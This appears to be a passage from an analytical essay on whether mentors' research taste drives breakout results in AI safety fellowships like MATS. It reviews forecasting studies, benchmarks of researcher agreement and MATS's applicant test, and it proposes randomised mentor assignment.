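To isolate the effect of a mentor's taste, we would need cases in which the mentor stopped giving advice but the other support continued. A fellowship could come closer to this than a university. If a mentor fell ill in the second week, the programme could keep paying the fellow and providing a research manager, computing resources and introductions to other researchers. A few such cases would be only weak evidence, but programmes could record them.

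### From years of training to 12 weeks

A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week has 12 hours of meetings in the main phase. The doctoral students in Waldinger's study worked on their dissertations for about three years, so meeting for an hour a week, 40 weeks a year, would have given them 120 hours. Kellogg Insight reports that Uzzi, one of Ma's co-authors, thinks mentors pass on unwritten knowledge best face to face. If fellows learn taste mainly by spending time with a mentor, we should expect them to learn much less in 12 weeks than they would in a doctorate. The extension adds time, but by then fellows work largely on their own.

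However, a fellow can benefit from a mentor's taste without acquiring it. Most of the studies of doctoral training can't detect this kind of help because they look at what students achieve over their careers. The closest parallel is Waldinger's finding that better professors made a large difference to dissertations, which students wrote while their professors could still influence the work.

Other differences make it hard to predict whether effects would be larger or smaller in fellowships. MATS screens mentors, so they may vary less in quality than German mathematics departments did. But an experiment on a language model may take hours, so a fellow can act on a mentor's suggestions many times in a few weeks. A mathematician or biologist might have needed months to find out whether a similar suggestion worked.

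Suppose the logarithm of citations is normally distributed and a mentor one standard deviation better than average raises it by 0.54 standard deviations, an effect the size of the one Kikuchi and Nakajima found. If citations vary as much as they did among MATS's Summer 2023 papers, the typical paper would get about twice as many citations as under an average mentor. The chance of a breakout paper, defined as one with enough citations to be in the top 1% under an average mentor, would rise from 1% to 3.7%.

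If a fellowship had only a quarter of that effect, the chance would rise from 1% to about 1.4%. We would need about 500 papers from average mentors and 500 from better ones to detect the larger difference 80% of the time, and about 10,000 of each to detect the smaller one. MATS had counted just over 220 papers in total by September 2026.

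## Tests of judgement about research ideas

If mentors' taste explains breakout results, some people must be better than others at judging research before anyone knows how it will turn out. They might be good at ranking ideas in advance, recognising an important anomaly, or knowing when to stop. MATS's definition of taste includes both choosing questions and deciding "when to cease or pivot a line of research". Experiments have mostly tested how well people rank ideas, and researchers have done badly.

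### Predicting which idea will work better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked 25 researchers in natural language processing (AI that deals with text) to predict which of two ideas would work better. The ideas in each pair were methods with the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. A conference paper had compared them on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and the winner was the method that did better on more of them.

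Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Of the researchers, 68% had published on the topic they were judging.

Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate of the five researchers on each topic, and these people were right 60% of the time. This is no evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them using the same pairs that they used to measure their accuracy. There were nine pairs per topic on average, and if five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

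The result does rule out some levels of skill. If each researcher had been right 60% of the time, and their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 68% of the time, and the chance of a score as low as 22 out of 45 would have been below 1%. If each had been right 55% of the time, that chance would have been about 10%, so a small amount of skill is still possible. It would be far less than in our earlier example, where a mentor's advice was right 70% of the time and saved 128 hours of work.

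These results are not enough to conclude that mentors lack taste. The 45 pairs were unusually hard. The researchers had published between 2 and 90 papers, so some had no more experience than a typical fellow, and nine pairs are too few to tell whether the most experienced did better. Most importantly, the researchers were predicting benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to whether a question is worth asking. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* (2025) uses a measure closer to influence, the rate at which papers gain citations, but it tests AI models rather than people.

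The results were partly predictable, however. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, compared with about 52% before training. On the 45 pairs that the researchers judged, it was right on 29, while the researchers' majority was right on 22. That difference could be due to chance, but the result on the full set is much more secure.

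This fits Nanda's view that taste is slow to learn because feedback is scarce. No researcher learns the results of 6,000 comparisons in a career, let alone in 12 weeks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that others had proposed, 19 written by experts and 24 by a language model. The researchers chose topics they knew and were then each randomly assigned an idea. Each spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored from 1 to 10 without knowing where the idea came from. Other reviewers had scored the ideas before anyone carried them out.

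| | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score before the work | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall score after the work | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Reviewers preferred the model's ideas before the experiments, but not afterwards. Their initial scores also barely predicted which of the experts' ideas would turn out best. But with only 19 projects, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the study can't rule out that reviewers have useful judgement.

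The excitement scores are the most relevant, because reviewers were rating whether the work would change the field. Their correlation was 0.21 for the experts' ideas and −0.32 for the model's. But the projects covered a narrow range. All of them tested new ways of prompting language models, and their average score after the work was low enough for a major conference to reject them. Reviewers might find it easier to tell a potential breakout result from an ordinary idea than to rank ordinary ideas.

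Reviewers' comments suggest why the early scores were poor. Reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they saw the experiments, they paid much more attention to results, missing comparisons and cost.

Si and colleagues did not let researchers change the core method, so that the results would reflect the original idea. This suited their purpose but excluded much of what a mentor does, since a good mentor might choose a mediocre idea and turn it into a good one over the next few weeks.

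Testing ideas may also work better than judging them. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed a method for reducing deception in language models that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The comparison used the agents' best method, so it is better evidence for the value of experiments than for the agents' foresight.

### Whether safety researchers agree

Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark comes closest to the decisions that fellows and mentors make. Ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, with six months to four years of experience, scored research proposals that a language model had written. Pairs of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

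Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that nobody has good judgement. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*, two researchers agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

For this to equal 53%, *p* would have to be about 62%. Agreement is therefore a weak test of skill when skill is moderate. It can also overstate skill, because researchers who follow the same fashion will agree even if the fashion is wrong.

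The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with people outside the pair rose to 68% for judgements they were now strongly confident in, which would correspond to *p* = 80% by the formula. But only about a fifth of the judgements were that confident, and agreement across all judgements did not improve. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from confident judgements with a large gap between the two scores, for which they estimate 77% agreement. The best AI model they tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

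Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently, 17% from misreading the proposal, and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. A mentor can correct a misreading or point out a missing paper in minutes, but the first two causes are closer to taste, and experienced people differ on both.

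No one carried out the proposals, so we don't know whose preferences were right. It also isn't clear that skill at predicting benchmark results carries over to safety research, where success is often hard to measure. Baig and colleagues treat this as an open question in a forum discussion of TASTE.

### What experts expected of emergent misalignment

Before publishing the emergent misalignment paper, Evans's group asked researchers who didn't know the result whether they could predict it. Evans called the exercise "a little survey" in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe the respondents as experts and say the survey showed that the result was "highly unexpected".

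Neither description gives the number of respondents or how likely they thought the result was, so we can't say how wrong they were. Someone who gave it a 20% chance and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance could both have been surprised. The descriptions also don't compare experienced mentors with newcomers, which is the comparison we need.

The survey is more useful as a check on hindsight. After the paper came out, some people on Twitter said the result was obvious. Evans replied that researchers had not expected it when asked beforehand, and Mowshowitz thinks most of those who claimed to have expected it were misremembering or misstating their earlier views. Mentors who recall sensing early that a project would succeed could easily be misremembering too.

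But someone who can't predict a result may still recognise its importance when they see it. Suppose two researchers each see 200 surprising results over several years. Only two of these matter, and neither researcher could have predicted them, so a forecasting test would give both researchers the same score. Both follow up 10% of the unimportant results, but the first follows up 80% of the important ones and the second 30%. They investigate almost the same number of results, about 21 and 20, but the first makes 1.6 discoveries on average and the second 0.6.

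Experts are also likely to have failed to predict breakout results, because a result everyone expected would attract less attention. The pseudonymous researcher Janus, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that noticing things matters especially in research on language models, because the systems are so complex that people are poor at working out the most interesting questions in advance. If so, tests of foresight don't measure the kind of taste that matters most for papers like the one on emergent misalignment.

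Nobody seems to have tested recognition directly. One way would be to show researchers raw results from obscure projects, some of which later proved important, and ask which they would investigate. Famous examples wouldn't work, because participants would already know the answer.

### Planning the next experiment and knowing when to stop

After noticing an anomaly, a researcher has to work out which experiments would show whether it is real. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) tests AI models on this. It gave seven models only the main claim from each of four safety papers, asked them to propose up to 64 further experiments per paper, and checked how many of the hidden experiments they had proposed.

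Between them, the models found all eight hidden experiments from one paper, but only two of seven from *Conditional Misalignment*, a 2026 paper by several members of the original emergent misalignment team. This could mean the team planned its experiments with unusual judgement, but five of the seven concerned the same training technique, so a model that didn't think of it would miss most of them. A commenter also pointed out that researchers often have many reasonable next steps, and a model gets no credit for a good experiment that the paper didn't include. No people took the test, so it can't show whether experienced mentors would do better than fellows.

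Deciding when to stop is the least tested of the three abilities. It is hard to test because researchers rarely find out what would have happened if they had continued. Si and colleagues' method could help, because their participants had to finish whatever idea they received. Mentors could read the interim results of such projects after 20 hours of work and say which they would drop. We could then compare their answers with the final scores.

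### The test MATS gives applicants

MATS gave applicants in Summer 2026 a two-part taste test that used a scenario about nanobots. An applicant who later joined OpenAI's stream says in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that the autumn version took about an hour and a half and was hard to prepare for.

Applicants who did well on the test were more likely to appear on a stream's list. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examines whether the test score helps to predict who appears on a list when the applicant's central score is already known. Adding the test score raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, but the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the test may have added nothing. The people who took it were also stronger applicants to begin with.

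MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of applicants who exceeded expectations. If those flags were right, someone using an AI model could score as well as the best applicants, regardless of their own taste. Only three of the 24 appeared on a stream's list.

There is no evidence yet that the test predicts research performance, because MATS did its analysis before mentors had rated the new fellows. Even with ratings, one cohort may be too small, because it would take about 85 tested fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and later performance. The two parts of the test correlate at 0.64, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, so they partly measure the same thing. This makes the score more consistent but doesn't show that the test measures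 taste.

### How much taste varies between researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needed an estimate of how much taste varies because its forecasts depend on how far better choices of experiments could speed up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, built a model of AI progress in which a researcher's taste relative to the median is roughly

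*T*(*z*) = 3.7^(*z*/3),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the median. A top researcher, at *z* = 3, is therefore 3.7 times as good as the median at choosing experiments. Each standard deviation adds about 55%, and someone at the 90th percentile is about 1.75 times as good as the median. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, assumed a similar gap of about three times between a company's median and best researchers.

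The direct evidence for this formula is a survey with 12 responses, which supported the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same amount. A standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was worth 1.01 times as much as one between the median and the top if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 times as much if the top researcher is the best of 100. But these are opinions about how much researchers differ, not measurements, and the people behind the model urge great caution about them. Lifland and colleagues say that predicting superhuman AI requires "much intuition and guesswork".

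People also tend to judge a colleague's taste by how well that colleague's projects have gone. Among MATS papers from Summer 2023, the standard deviation between papers by the same senior author was a factor of four. A gap of 3.7 times between two researchers' results could therefore come from one being moderately lucky, and survey respondents may find it hard to tell luck from taste.

Pay is also a poor measure of research taste. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* notes that the best-paid AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc, but calls it naive to conclude simply that they are vastly better. If a company spends $1 billion a year on experiments, a researcher who makes that spending 1% more productive is worth $10 million a year. Large differences in pay are therefore compatible with small differences in taste.

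### Assigning fellows and ideas at random

None of these tests shows whether a mentor with good taste makes a fellow's paper more influential. The best way to find out would be to assign fellows to mentors at random, instead of matching them by both sides' rankings as MATS does now.

A programme could randomly assign fellows to mentors without forcing anyone into an unsuitable project. It would first admit fellows to a shared pool, as the Anthropic stream at MATS does. Fellows would list several mentors they would happily work with, and mentors would do the same for fellows. Where more than one match suited everyone, the programme would choose by lottery. Each group of mentors in the lottery would then get fellows of equal ability, apart from chance differences, so any lasting difference in the fellows' results would be a mentor effect.

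Most mentors take only one or two fellows, so the programme would have to compare groups of mentors. Before the draw, it could separate mentors who had already supervised a breakout result from those who had not. As with fellows who changed mentors, detecting a doubling of citations would take about 64 fellows in each group. With 40 fellows entering the lottery in each cohort, MATS could reach that total of 128 in four cohorts, or about 16 months. A 3.7-fold difference would take only about 18 fellows in each group. Each group would also need many mentors, or one exceptional mentor could account for the whole difference.

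This experiment would measure the mentor's whole contribution, including contacts and computing resources. To isolate taste, the programme could give every fellow the same resources and assign the research question separately from the adviser. The logarithm of a paper's citations would then be

*y* = *q* + *g* + *f* + *e*,

where *q* is the effect of the question, *g* the effect of the adviser's guidance, *f* the fellow effect and *e* luck. Some fellows would work on a question from a well-known mentor with a different adviser, and others would work on someone else's question with the well-known mentor's advice. If the well-known mentors' questions did better whoever advised the fellow, that would be evidence of taste in Olah's sense. If their guidance helped whatever the question, the benefit would come from later decisions, which only Nanda's definition includes, or from other kinds of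 help.

The same experiment could test mentors' foresight. All the mentors would score every question before the draw, including ones they would normally reject. The programme could later check whether the highest-scoring questions led to better papers, and whether some mentors' scores were more accurate than others'. To test decisions about stopping, whenever a mentor advised a fellow to drop a project, the programme could toss a coin to decide whether the project stopped or ran for another two weeks. The extra two weeks would take up a sixth of the main phase, so fellows would need to agree in advance.

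Breakout results are too rare to be the main outcome. Reviewers could instead score papers without seeing the authors' names, so that a famous mentor's reputation doesn't influence the scores. Citations could serve as a second measure a few years later. Si and colleagues spent roughly $120,000 on participants and reviewers, excluding computing. A fellowship already pays its fellows, so its main extra expense would be the reviews, which cost Si and colleagues about $9,000.

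Random assignment would still have drawbacks. It would remove any benefit from fellows and mentors choosing each other well. Fellows also talk to mentors outside their stream, which would make the groups more alike. And people may put less effort into a question they didn't choose. In Si and colleagues' study, 23 of the 66 people who started did not finish, although nearly all of them gave personal reasons. A programme would need to include unfinished projects in its results, because otherwise a mentor whose fellows gave up on the weakest ideas would appear to have better taste.
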